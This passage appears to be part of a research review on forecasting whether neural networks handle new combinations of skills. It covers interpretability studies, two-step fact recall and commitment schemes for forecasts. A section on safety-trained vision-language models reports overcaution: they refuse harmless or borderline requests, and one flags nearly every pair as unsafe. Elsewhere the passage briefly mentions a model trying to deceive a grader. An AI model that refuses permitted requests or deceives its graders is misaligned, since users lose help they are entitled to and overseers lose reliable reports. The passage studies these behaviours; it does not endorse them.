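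An and Du trained small Transformers on a simplified version of SCAN, with commands made up of verbs, "twice", "thrice" and the connecting word "then". In the main experiment, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands, but none into the test commands. As they added more noise words, average test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and homomorphism error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The error for "then" hardly changed. A fitted curve relating accuracy to the error for "twice" and "thrice" accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy between noise levels (R² = 0.73).

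That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy varied by only about five percentage points in total, and An and Du fitted the curve to results they already had and did not use it to predict new ones. They also report no baseline. They say accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, so a forecaster could have ranked the conditions just by counting the noise words in the training data.

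They also tried to reduce the error directly. They added it to the quantity that the network minimises during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × HE

λ determines how much weight the error gets. Compared with networks trained normally at the same noise levels, these networks had lower homomorphism error and higher accuracy on the test. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but with only five random seeds. This is better evidence than the correlation, because An and Du intervened on the error instead of observing it. But they didn't compare their method with other training penalties, which might have helped just as much.

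There is a more basic problem with how they defined the representation of a combination. For the training penalty, they took it to be the average of the activity for the verb and the activity for the modifier:

representation of "jump twice" = ½ × (activity for "jump" + activity for "twice")

The operation ⋆ receives both of these as input, so it only has to learn to take an average. For example, if the activity were (2, 0) for "jump" and (0, 4) for "twice", the target would be (1, 2). An operation that averages its inputs would have no error for any network, including one that can't execute "jump twice". In An and Du's more general definition, the operation receives only the activity for the verb. The error depends largely on how well one can predict the activity for "twice" from that for "jump", which doesn't measure whether the network has combined the two correctly either. The penalty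 may have improved accuracy by making the network's activity smaller or more regular, without making it more compositional.

The test also mixes new combinations with greater length. In the noise experiment, the training commands contained at most two verbs, while the test commands contained between 5 and 12. Length alone had caused failures on SCAN, so a fairer test would hold out combinations such as "jump twice" in commands of familiar length. Networks trained on single-verb commands, which never included "then", still scored 35% to 47% on this test. They are unlikely to have got so many long sequences exactly right, so the accuracy figures may include partial credit.

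*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* proposes another measure, based on how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of the input changes. It includes a proof that a network with a high score on its training data can do only a limited amount worse on new combinations. But the limit contains an unspecified constant, so a forecaster can't calculate it for a particular network from the proof alone.

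### Comparing the three studies

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | An and Du |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measurement | Whether a known mechanism is at work | Attention patterns | Error in predicting a combination's representation from its parts |
| Inputs needed for it | The test inputs | Ordinary inputs | Training inputs |
| What it predicts | Whether each answer is right | Which rule a network follows | Average accuracy at each noise level |
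| Baseline without internals | Output confidence, usually worse | Training settings, better if familiar and near chance if new | None |
| Held-out combinations | No | Arguably | Yes, but all much longer than in training |

Together, the studies show that a model's internal activity can contain information about its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs that its ordinary scores lack. Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because their networks all had nearly the same scores but behaved differently on new inputs. In the bracket study, a simple external predictor did better than the internal measurements under familiar conditions but became almost useless when conditions changed. Huang and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Confidence lost much of its value when the city examples were unusual, but counterfactual simulation already predicted better than confidence on four of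 the five tasks before any changes. I would give An and Du's results little weight until someone repeats them with a different definition of the combined representation.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) also found an internal measurement more informative than ordinary accuracy, in this case for image recognition. The researchers measured how much a network's internal activity varied, and in how many directions, among pictures of the same kind of object. Networks whose activity varied in few directions tended to do worse when the researchers reused their representations to recognise new kinds of object. The researchers also compared two published versions of each of 20 network designs. The newer versions were more accurate on ordinary pictures, but the older ones often did better on new kinds of object, and the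 internal measure predicted this better than ordinary accuracy did. These forecasts were made from familiar inputs, although new kinds of object are not combinations of familiar ones.

### General-purpose tools

All these researchers chose measurements to suit a particular task. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose tools for reading a model's activity also improve forecasts. They first had an AI system search a language model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edit the prompts, and measure how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, so the AI system renamed the parameters.

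A second AI system, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. It saw the original prompt and response, but not the result of the edit. Some forecasters could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, to examine the target model's internal activity. Forecasts made with any of these tools were no more accurate than those made from the text alone. This held for two target models and three families of forecasting model, even after the researchers tried to get the forecasters to use the tools better.

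The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, one tool indicated that the model was probably generating a whole number between two limits. In other cases, they misled the forecaster or missed the relevant information. They usually identified the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the forecaster could already see in the text, but almost never showed how one caused the other. An explained circuit would show that causal link, but these tools don't produce explained circuits.

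Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that the tools may be more useful for complex ones, such as a model's attempt to deceive a grader. The edits also weren't held-out combinations. Still, the study includes the comparison missing from An and Du's, and unlike in Huang and colleagues' method, its forecasters couldn't run the test input. The results may differ because of the tools. Huang and colleagues knew which mechanism to look for, and Li and colleagues knew the two possible rules, while Karvonen and colleagues' forecasters had to work out what mattered from a general description of the model's activity. Forecasters of new combinations will often have to do the same, because they rarely know in advance how a model combines the skills.

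## Can a known mechanism tell us in advance which combinations will fail?

In small networks trained on artificial tasks, forecasters can use a known mechanism to predict which combinations will fail. In most studies of these networks, however, researchers saw the failures before they traced the mechanism. A forecaster who knew the training data, or who had tested a few combinations, could usually have predicted the same failures without looking inside the network. Knowing the mechanism has helped most with predicting the effects of changing the network.

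### Recalling two facts in a row

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a language model needs to know that Stevie Wonder sang it and that his mother was Lula Hardaway. Researchers call the link between the two facts, here Stevie Wonder, the *bridge entity*. A model can know both facts and still get the combined question wrong, and the compositionality gap measures how often this happens.

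Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this problem in small Transformers trained from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, or 40,000 in all. Each fact links two entities, as "sung by" links a song to a singer. During training, the network saw every fact individually, along with about 270,000 two-step questions and their answers. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the network saw the other 5%, the *withheld facts*, only individually. It had to answer two-step questions immediately, without writing down the bridge entity.

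The network had learnt its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never got more than about 9% of new two-step questions right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it could answer almost all the new questions that used facts from the 95%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement *grokking*. On questions that combined two withheld facts, it still got 0% right after two million steps, although it had learnt both facts.

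Another task was comparison, such as saying which of two people is older. Here too, some facts appeared in training only on their own. But after long training, the network could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. Both tasks combine two known facts, so a forecaster who had seen only the result for two-step questions would probably have expected failure again.

### Where the network stores its facts

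A Transformer passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer normally has its own connections. If the network stores a fact only in its early layers, the later ones can't look it up. Wang and colleagues' network had eight layers. To trace the calculation, they translated the activity at each layer into the word it most resembled, and swapped activity between questions to see which parts affected the answer. On two-step questions, the network worked like this:

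1. The layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and store the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder.
2. The same layers pass on the second relation, such as "mother of", without using it yet.
3. The layers after the fifth combine the two and look up the second fact, such as who Stevie Wonder's mother was.

The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact. A copy in the lower layers is enough to answer a question about a single fact, so training doesn't push the network to store another one higher up unless the fact also comes second in some of the two-step training questions. The withheld facts never did. On the questions it failed, the network still found the right bridge entity, but its upper layers didn't contain the second fact.

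The network looks up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, and the upper layers only compare them. Comparison therefore doesn't require a second copy of the facts, and a fact that has never appeared in a comparison is stored in the same place as one that has.

This accounts for both results, but Wang and colleagues knew the results before they examined the network's internals. Their account did suggest a further experiment, because every fact would be available to both the lower and upper layers if they had the same connections. When the researchers made the last four layers share their connections with the first four, the network did learn to combine withheld facts, though much more slowly than the others. This is good evidence for the account, although sharing also changes the network in other ways, such as reducing the number of separate connections. Sharing also doesn't fix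 every failure to combine. The Universal Transformer, which also reuses connections across layers, did about as badly as other networks on CFQ's hardest splits.

### Only the second fact matters

Because the lower layers contain all the facts, the storage account also implies that a withheld fact should cause failure only when it comes second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found this pattern in similar networks, although the networks took longer to learn questions with a withheld first fact. When they also kept some of the other facts out of second place in every training question, the network failed on new questions that had those facts second, even if it had used them in first place.

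A forecaster could have derived all of this a year earlier from Wang and colleagues' account, whereas Ye and colleagues explained the pattern only after observing it. Their result also provides a rule that a model will fail a two-step question if the question's second fact was never the second step of a question in training. Anyone with the training data can apply this rule without access to the network.

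A forecaster who had only test scores could do nearly as well as one who knew the mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' data, each fact can come second in about 20 questions, and if a model fails one of these questions, it will probably fail the others. The forecaster could therefore test one question for each of the 2,000 withheld facts and predict the results of about 40,000 questions. A forecaster who knew the mechanism would need none of these tests, but would still have to find out which facts the upper layers contain.

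Examining a network's internal activity can also mislead a forecaster. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from this activity in 92% of cases at a stage when the network could answer hardly any new two-step questions. The presence of the bridge entity therefore doesn't by itself justify forecasting a correct answer.

### Changing the network to test the account

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, ran a more specific test. They argued that when a network is trained on a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers only learn to pass it on. If so, the upper layers should improve once they are trained to look up the fact themselves. The researchers then trained only the upper layers of an already trained network on the withheld facts, presenting them as internal activity of the kind the lower layers produce, instead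 of as words. This training included no two-step questions, but accuracy on questions with a withheld second fact rose substantially.

A forecaster who knows the mechanism has a clear advantage here. The network had already learned the withheld facts, so its scores gave no reason to expect that more practice on them would help.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which the first and last four layers share connections. The table compares the results for all four kinds of question.

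| First fact | Second fact | Separate connections | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | Perfect | 100% |
| Withheld | Used in two-step training | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-step training | Withheld | Near chance | 97% |
| Withheld | Withheld | Near chance | 84% |

The storage account predicts the improvement in the last two rows, but not its size. A network based on the newer Llama design scored only 54% with two withheld facts. Zhang and colleagues also built natural-language questions from the fact database Wikidata. On these, the two designs scored between 62% and 79% when the second fact was withheld.

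### The same recall in larger models

The evidence from large language models is less clear, partly because outsiders don't know which facts came second in the training text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that these models compute the final answer in their middle to upper layers. The researchers could read the correct answer from a model's activity at the end of the question in 71% to 86% of cases where the model answered correctly, but also in 33% to 65% of cases where it answered incorrectly. A forecaster who took a readable correct answer as a sign of success would often have been wrong.

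*Back Attention* (2025) describes a model that stores second facts in layers 20 to 31. In the questions the model got wrong, information about the bridge entity arrived only at layer 28, too late to use most of those layers. This information also made the bridge entity itself a more likely answer, so the model might name a singer when asked for the singer's mother. This forecast of the wrong answer is useful, but the researchers derived it from questions the model had already failed. Anyone who had read a few of the wrong answers could probably have made the same forecast without knowing the mechanism.

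Other results don't fit the order of layers in the small networks. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 study, examined three-step questions that Llama3 had answered correctly. On average, the final answer became readable at about the fifth layer, but the two intermediate entities only at about the 15th and 18th. If the model looked up one fact after another, the final answer should appear last. Perhaps it had learnt some of the answers as direct associations, or perhaps it doesn't use an entity at the point where researchers can first read it. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a large model recalls facts in the same order as a small network.

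### Writing down the bridge entity

If a model first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the name becomes part of its input. The lower layers can then look up his mother just as they would for a question about a single fact. If the storage account is right, writing down the bridge entity should prevent most failures that come from missing copies in the upper layers. This is consistent with the results of Pruthi and colleagues and of Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found an advantage for written steps, though neither study tested where models store their facts.

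Writing out the steps is less useful when the hard part is finding them. Wang and colleagues gave two language models a comparison task that required finding two linking entities among thousands of facts in the prompt. Guessing would score 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% when it answered directly and 12% when it reasoned in writing, usually because it concluded that nobody could determine the answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored 33% and 31%. Both models are very outdated, and they had to search a prompt instead of recalling facts from training, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would handle two-step recall.

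### A circuit traced step by step

The storage account identifies where a network looks up facts, but not how. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced a calculation in much more detail in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. Their Transformer has two layers that process the problem and two that generate the answer. It solved 98% of new problems in a task resembling Lake and Baroni's meta-learning episodes.

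For example, the prompt might define A as red and B as blue, and include the worked example "A S B = blue red". The question is "B S A". The symbol S swaps the two colours, so the answer is "red blue". The network finds it by matching positions:

1. In the definitions, A and B pick up their positions in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. Each colour picks up this number from its symbol. Red now has question position 3, and blue has question position 1.
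3. In the worked example, each colour on the right picks up the position of its symbol on the left. Blue gets example position 3, because B is third in "A S B", and red gets example position 1.
4. To write the first word, the network attends to the first colour on the right of the worked example, which is blue, and picks up its example position, 3.
5. It then attends to the colour with question position 3, which is red, and writes "red".

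The network repeats the last two steps for the next word. The next colour in the worked example is red, with example position 1. The colour with question position 1 is blue, so the network writes "blue".

Specific attention heads carry out each of these steps. When the researchers disabled the main head for the first step and a similar one, the colours lost their question positions, as expected if the later steps depend on the first.

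Tang and colleagues then made an edit whose effect they could predict. They swapped the question positions of A and B at the first step and left the rest of the calculation alone. If their account was right, the head that finds the first word should now attend to blue instead of red, and it did. This is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, because a wrong account would probably have predicted something else. But they point out that the edit did not completely change the words the network wrote, since several other heads do similar work. Their successful prediction was about attention, which is a weaker result than predicting a change in the answer.

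The edit also tested the circuit rather than a new combination. A forecaster who always predicted success on new problems would be right 98% of the time, so knowing the circuit would be more useful only if it helped identify some of the other 2%. The circuit does suggest that the network would probably fail on a function that acts on three symbols. Functions in the training problems acted on at most two, so a third would occupy a position that had never held one. But someone who knew only the training problems would make the same forecast.

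### Adding numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) traced a network that combines two quite different skills, looking up variables and adding. A typical problem is "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", and the answer is 36. Sums wrap around at 59, like hours on a clock, so 40 + 20 = 1.

The researchers left about 30% of number pairs out of the training data in every form. If they left out 1 + 3, for example, they also left out c + 3 when c is 1. They also kept certain variables out of first or second place in the sum. The trained network correctly solved 99.4% of problems with new number pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables in new places.

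The network first fetches each variable's number. A later part adds the two numbers, in the same way whether they came from variables or were already in the sum. On its own, this part added 99.94% of all number pairs correctly. Someone who knew this could have forecast that the network would add variables as reliably as numbers, provided it fetched the right numbers. But the researchers measured the network's success before they explained it, and multiplying its scores for fetching and adding would have given much the same forecast.

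A temporary failure during training is more interesting for a forecaster. The network failed on the variable b whenever it came second in the sum, which the researchers traced to unusually weak attention to b in the first layer. In another training run with the same settings, the network instead had trouble with k when it came first.

A forecaster therefore could not have predicted from the settings and the training rules which variable each copy would fail on. The attention to b would have made that prediction possible, because the researchers could measure it from the network's connections without running any of the withheld problems. But Exoo and colleagues looked for it only once they had seen the failure, so they were explaining the failure after the fact. Running a few problems with each variable would also have easily revealed which one failed.

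### A part that does better than the whole

A mechanism can exist inside a network without determining what the network does. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small Transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical forms. In the training data, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test included sentences such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where "in the room" describes the indirect object.

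The networks got 47% of these sentences right in Japanese and 55% in logical form. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each network for a subnetwork that would do better. After they removed roughly a third to a half of the connections, the remaining subnetwork scored 91% on both tasks. Other parts of the network apparently interfered with it, so a forecaster who had found the subnetwork might have expected too much of the whole network. The search also used test sentences of the new kind, so a forecaster could not have used the subnetwork to predict the results in advance.

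The subnetwork did not rely entirely on grammar either. The researchers erased its information about which phrases describe indirect objects. If it had needed that information for every sentence, its accuracy should have fallen to zero, but accuracy fell much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that it partly used some other, non-compositional method. A forecaster who assumed it followed the grammatical rule would have been wrong about how it reached some correct answers, and possibly about which other sentences it could handle.

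When the phrase described the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the full networks scored almost 0%. Predicting this required no knowledge of their internals, because networks had failed on the same kind of sentence in COGS five years earlier.

### How far the method has scaled

The networks in these detailed studies have between two and eight layers. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern of success and failure when they made theirs larger, and Zhang and colleagues extended the storage account to natural language. But both groups chose the training questions, so they knew which combinations were new. In pretrained language models, researchers have found parts of a similar process, but also an order of layers that doesn't fit it. Tang and colleagues say that tracing their small circuit took a lot of manual work and that large models will require at least partly automated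 methods. None of these studies predicted which new combinations a frontier model would fail on.

A developer could still test the storage account on a large model without tracing all of its circuits. The developer could train the model on separate facts about an invented company, so that none of them had ever been the second step of a two-step question. Suppose the model learns that a certain famous singer founded the company and that its newest product is called Varo. If the model has to answer immediately, the account predicts that it can learn to name the founder's mother, because only the first step uses a new fact. It should fail to name the newest product of the company that the singer founded, because the second step uses a new fact. The developer could write down both predictions before asking the model either question.

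## Do safety-trained models mishandle combinations of inputs they handle separately?

In published tests, language models trained to decline harmful requests often misjudge a picture and a question together even when they judge each correctly alone. They miss harm that arises only from the combination, and they refuse harmless requests because one part looks alarming. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

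### Why harm does not follow from the parts

Anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean in SCAN can work out the right answer to "jump twice". Whether a combined input is harmful can't be worked out from its parts in the same way. Asking where the lift is sounds harmless, but if the person's photo shows the building on fire, directing them to it could kill them. A photo of a battlefield may be alarming, but asking which war it shows is an ordinary history question.

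He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, illustrate this with a sling for lifting loads. They cross two pictures with two requests and record whether picture and request together establish a risk (1) or not (0):

| | Lift a load | Use it unloaded in a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows damage | 1 | 0 |
| Picture shows another part | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is the effect of changing the request for the first picture, minus its effect for the second:

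(1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

Earlier sections used "interaction" to describe a model's scores, but here it describes the correct verdicts, which are the same for every model. The multiplication rule and its limits don't apply here, because they assume that a model that gets both parts right also gets the whole right.

### Two harmless parts

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) tested models only on harmful combinations of harmless parts. The researchers wrote 167 cases, each with a picture and a question that they had checked for obvious harm. In one scenario, about flying a kite near power lines, the question can mention the kite while only the picture shows the power lines. The safety filters of two commercial systems rated about 95% of the inputs as safe.

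GPT-4V, the best of 15 models, gave a safe answer in 53% of cases, and the median for the others was 24%. All of these models are now outdated. The scores depended on how the cases were written. Gemini 1.5 gave safe answers to 52% of the cases that people wrote without AI help and 75% of a second set that people wrote with help from GPT-4o.

Because every case was harmful, a model could have scored 100% by refusing everything, so the researchers also recorded whether answers were useful. GPT-4o's answers were both safe and useful in 47% of the human-written cases.

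### Judging the parts and the whole

To find out whether a model misjudges a combination or one of its parts, an evaluator has to ask the model about the combination and about each part separately. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLSU* with 8,187 pairs of real pictures and short texts. People rated each picture, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, as many history lessons do, and models should usually respond to it helpfully.

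When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, the models rated about 90% of pairs correctly. When two safe parts made an unsafe pair, they rated only 20% to 55% correctly, and guessing would have scored 33%. There were only about 40 such pairs, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between these scores and 90% is too large to be explained that way.

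The next table shows accuracy over the whole test for three of the models.

| Model | Picture alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68% | 81% | 63% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of combining the parts. Slightly more than half of the pictures and texts were safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored over 50% on them. On the pairs, giving the same answer every time would have scored no more than 40%, whichever answer it was.

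In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both parts correctly. Palaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that models cannot reason about combinations, which seems too strong. Suppose the 34% applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which misjudged about 35% of pairs. Then it got both parts right but the pair wrong in about 12% of cases. Its scores on the separate parts imply that it got both right in 53% to 72% of cases. So it would have misjudged 16% to 22% of the pairs whose parts it had judged correctly, compared with at least 48% of the others.

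Knowing that a model judges the parts correctly therefore helps forecast how it will judge an average pair. It helps much less for pairs whose parts are safe separately but unsafe together, where the models did worst.

### Refusing because one part looks alarming

The models also tended to rate safe and borderline pairs too severely if either part was unsafe. In a separate experiment, Palaskar and colleagues measured how often two models refused to answer. With a general instruction that stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs, but also 62% of borderline ones. When the instruction stressed helpfulness instead, it refused 54% of unsafe pairs and 10% of borderline ones. A forecast of a model's refusal rate therefore has to specify the instruction.

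*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on both kinds of error, using cases where harm arises only from the combination of inputs and harmless requests that contain an alarming element, such as violence in a game.

| Model | Harmful combinations handled safely | Harmless requests answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 59% | 87% |
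| Ovis2.5-9B | 36% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 93% |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score of all 16 models on harmful combinations and the worst on harmless requests, so some of its apparent safety probably came from refusing too readily. Its reasoning version made fewer errors on one of these and more on the other. But Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, did well on harmless requests and almost matched Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful combinations, so a model can do well on both.

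Tests without harmless cases can make an overcautious model look excellent. In Palaskar and colleagues' comparison, the model GLM-4.1V flagged 99.5% of cases in an older test that contains only harmful combinations. On their own pairs, with borderline pairs counted as safe, its accuracy was 41%. A program that labeled every pair unsafe would have scored 33%, so GLM-4.1V was probably flagging most pairs.

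A model can also pass a safety test without combining the inputs. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that the text alone revealed the risk in widely used tests, so training on text was enough to do well on them. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) discusses answers that are "safe by accident" because the model didn't recognise what was in the picture. Neither kind of success is a good reason to expect the model to handle other combinations safely.

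### Why the combinations fail

Misreading the picture doesn't explain most of the failures. *SafeGesture* (2026) tested whether models can judge a hand gesture in a described situation. GPT-4o misread only 1.3% of the gestures, but it misjudged 44% of the cases even when the researchers told it which gesture the picture showed.

Liu and colleagues replaced each picture and question with a single sentence that had the same meaning, and gave these sentences to 13 of their models. Twelve handled the harmful cases better in this form, but by no more than 14 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, improved from 55% to 63%, so most of its failures remained without the pictures.

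*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a more general explanation, which it calls *mismatched generalisation*. Models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, which uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training. They can therefore respond competently to some inputs that safety training never prepared them for. Combinations are likely to be among these inputs, because developers can cover many kinds of alarming picture and text but only a small share of the ways to pair them. In a small test of one open-weight model, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that safety training held up less well against combined inputs than against separate ones.

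Measurements inside vision-language models fit this explanation. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) trained a simple classifier on text-only instructions to tell safe from unsafe ones by a model's internal activity. When the instructions came with pictures, the classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The signs of danger it had learnt from text evidently didn't carry over well. This doesn't establish that the model's refusals depend on the same signs.

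But mismatched generalisation is probably only part of the explanation. It describes models that have an ability but fail to use it cautiously. Palaskar and colleagues, however, asked their models directly whether each pair was safe, and the models still got many wrong. Telling GPT-4o to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together raised its accuracy from 51% to 57%. The same instruction didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, whose difficulty may lie in the judgement itself.

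Safety training may also teach models to react to alarming parts of an input. That would explain why they refuse harmless combinations and miss harmful ones, but none of these studies tested this explanation by changing the training.

### What this means for forecasts

A forecaster has to work out the correct verdict on a combination before predicting whether the model will reach it. The first step is uncertain too. When two safe parts made an unsafe pair, two of Palaskar and colleagues' trained annotators agreed on the pair's rating only 83% of the time.

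The costliest error is usually to forecast a safe response where the model will do harm. Let p be the probability of a harmful response to a combination, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of investigating a combination that turns out to be fine. Investigating is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a dangerous failure is 50 times as bad as investigating needlessly, the evaluator should investigate whenever the probability of a dangerous failure is above about 2%. Suppose the true probability is 5% and the forecaster says 1%. The evaluator will wrongly skip the combination, but the forecaster's expected Brier score will be only 0.0016 worse than if the forecast had been 5%. An evaluator who cares about rare harm should therefore also count the dangerous failures that a forecaster missed.

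Needless refusals can also cause harm. A person in a burning building needs to know that the lift is dangerous and where the stairs are, and a refusal gives them neither. In the study with the sling, He and colleagues distinguish four responses for this reason: answering normally, answering with a warning, asking for something to be checked, and refusing. A forecast that a model will "act safely" leaves unclear which of these to expect.

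A model can have high average accuracy and still mishandle rare harmful combinations, just as it can mishandle rare interactions between skills. Unsafe pairs made of two safe parts are about 0.5% of Palaskar and colleagues' test, and they may be rarer in use. If one request in 10,000 is a harmful combination of harmless parts, and a model mishandles half of them, it avoids this error in 99.995% of requests. At a million requests a day, it would give 50 harmful answers daily, and a small random sample would probably contain none of them.

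A model's correct handling of separate inputs is weak evidence that it will handle combinations of them correctly. Suppose an evaluator has 50 harmless pictures and 50 harmless questions, and a model correctly accepts all 100. The evaluator can form 2,500 pairs from them, some of which may be harmful. A model that understands combinations would pass the 100 separate tests, but so would a model that reacts only to a picture or question that is alarming by itself, and that model would miss every harmful pair. The evaluator can distinguish these models using sets of four like the one with the sling. A model that reacts only to visible damage will object to the damaged sling both in the lesson and under a load.

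## How can forecasts be fixed before the test combinations are drawn?

Forecasters can fix their forecasts by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file, before a public source of random numbers picks the test combinations. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but once the forecasters reveal them, anyone can check that they are unchanged. This record, called a *forecast commitment*, stops forecasters from changing their forecasts after seeing the test combinations, and the random draw stops evaluators from picking combinations that suit them. Neither stops a developer from running its own model in private beforehand.

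### The order of the steps

A test with a forecast commitment could go like this:

1. The developer freezes the model and its settings, and the evaluator records a fingerprint of it.
2. The evaluator publishes the list of skills, the rule for joining them into a task, the marking rules, and the program that will draw the test items.
3. Each forecaster writes down a probability of success for every combination, or writes a program that computes one.
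4. Each forecaster publishes a hash of that file.
5. A public random number, which nobody could have known until then, determines which combinations to test.
6. The evaluator runs the model on those combinations and grades the answers.
7. The forecasters reveal their files, and anyone can check the hashes and compute the scores.

Each step protects the ones after it. A developer that could still change the model after forecasting could train it to fit the forecasts. An evaluator who could still change the marking rules could make a forecaster look good or bad, since small changes to those rules shifted GPT-4's scores on Skill-Mix considerably. If the combinations were drawn before the forecasts were hashed, forecasters could test the model on them, or at least think harder about them than about the rest. And if forecasters revealed their files before the grading, the graders could favour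 one of them, perhaps without noticing.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) hashed the system, the commands for every competing method, the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses before producing any model output on a test, and then ran the test once. When the researchers later found a flaw in their measurements, they wrote an amendment for a test whose outputs they had not yet read, and published the amendment's hash and date too. This seems a good way to handle the mistakes that are bound to turn up.

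### Is it still the same model?

If the evaluator has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a hash of the weights file identifies the model exactly. Most users of commercial models have only a model name and access over the internet. The provider may store the weights less precisely to save money, add hidden instructions or change how long the model reasons, and any of these can change the answers.

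Outsiders can partly check this by asking trivial questions. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models by how often they give each answer to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". *Forty Questions* (2026) used 40 one-word answers to identify which of 94 models had produced them, and was correct 92.5% of the time. It also checked 96 commercial connections, of which 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was a different model, one may have had a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

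An evaluator could ask such questions before the forecasts and again during the test. Comparing the answers would probably reveal a swapped model, but would probably miss a small amount of extra training on the skills being tested. An auditor should therefore hold a copy of the weights when a licence depends on the result.

### What a hash does

The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a widely used hashing method, SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash, so a forecaster can't publish a hash now and later produce a different file that matches it.

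A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess its contents. If a forecaster hashes the probability for a single pair, to two decimal places, there are only 101 possibilities, from 0.00 to 1.00. Anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. The forecaster therefore adds a long random string, called a *salt*, before hashing, and reveals it together with the forecast.

If each combination has its own salt, the forecaster can later reveal only the forecasts for the drawn combinations and keep the rest sealed for another draw. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use separate salted hashes this way for private data sets, such as the questions in a secret AI benchmark. Their method needs about 67 bytes per item, or about 11 megabytes for 161,700 forecasts. They also recommend that an auditor count any drawn item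 the holder fails to reveal as failed. The equivalent for a forecaster would be the worst possible score on that item, since the forecaster could otherwise get a better score by claiming to have lost the bad forecasts.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when somebody wrote it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the hash of its research plan and the time the plan was frozen, to the second, but notes that only the researchers' private files record that time. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) has the same limitation and also discloses it. Readers have to trust such records. For a contested test, forecasters should send their hashes to several independent parties, each of which signs a receipt with the time.

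### Drawing in public

If the evaluator picks the random numbers, the forecasters have to trust the evaluator. A *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule, removes the need for this trust. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes one that publishes a 512-bit number about once a minute, with a time stamp and a signature. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old number without being detected.

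The procedure NIST recommends is to publish a statement S that says exactly how the draw will work and which future number R it will use. When R appears, everybody computes

seed = Hash(S followed by R)

and feeds the seed into the published program. For the 20 writing skills, the program might number the 190 pairs, shuffle them with the seed and take the first 100. Anyone who repeats this gets the same 100 pairs. If S also lists the forecasters' hashes, it is clear which forecasts the draw belongs to.

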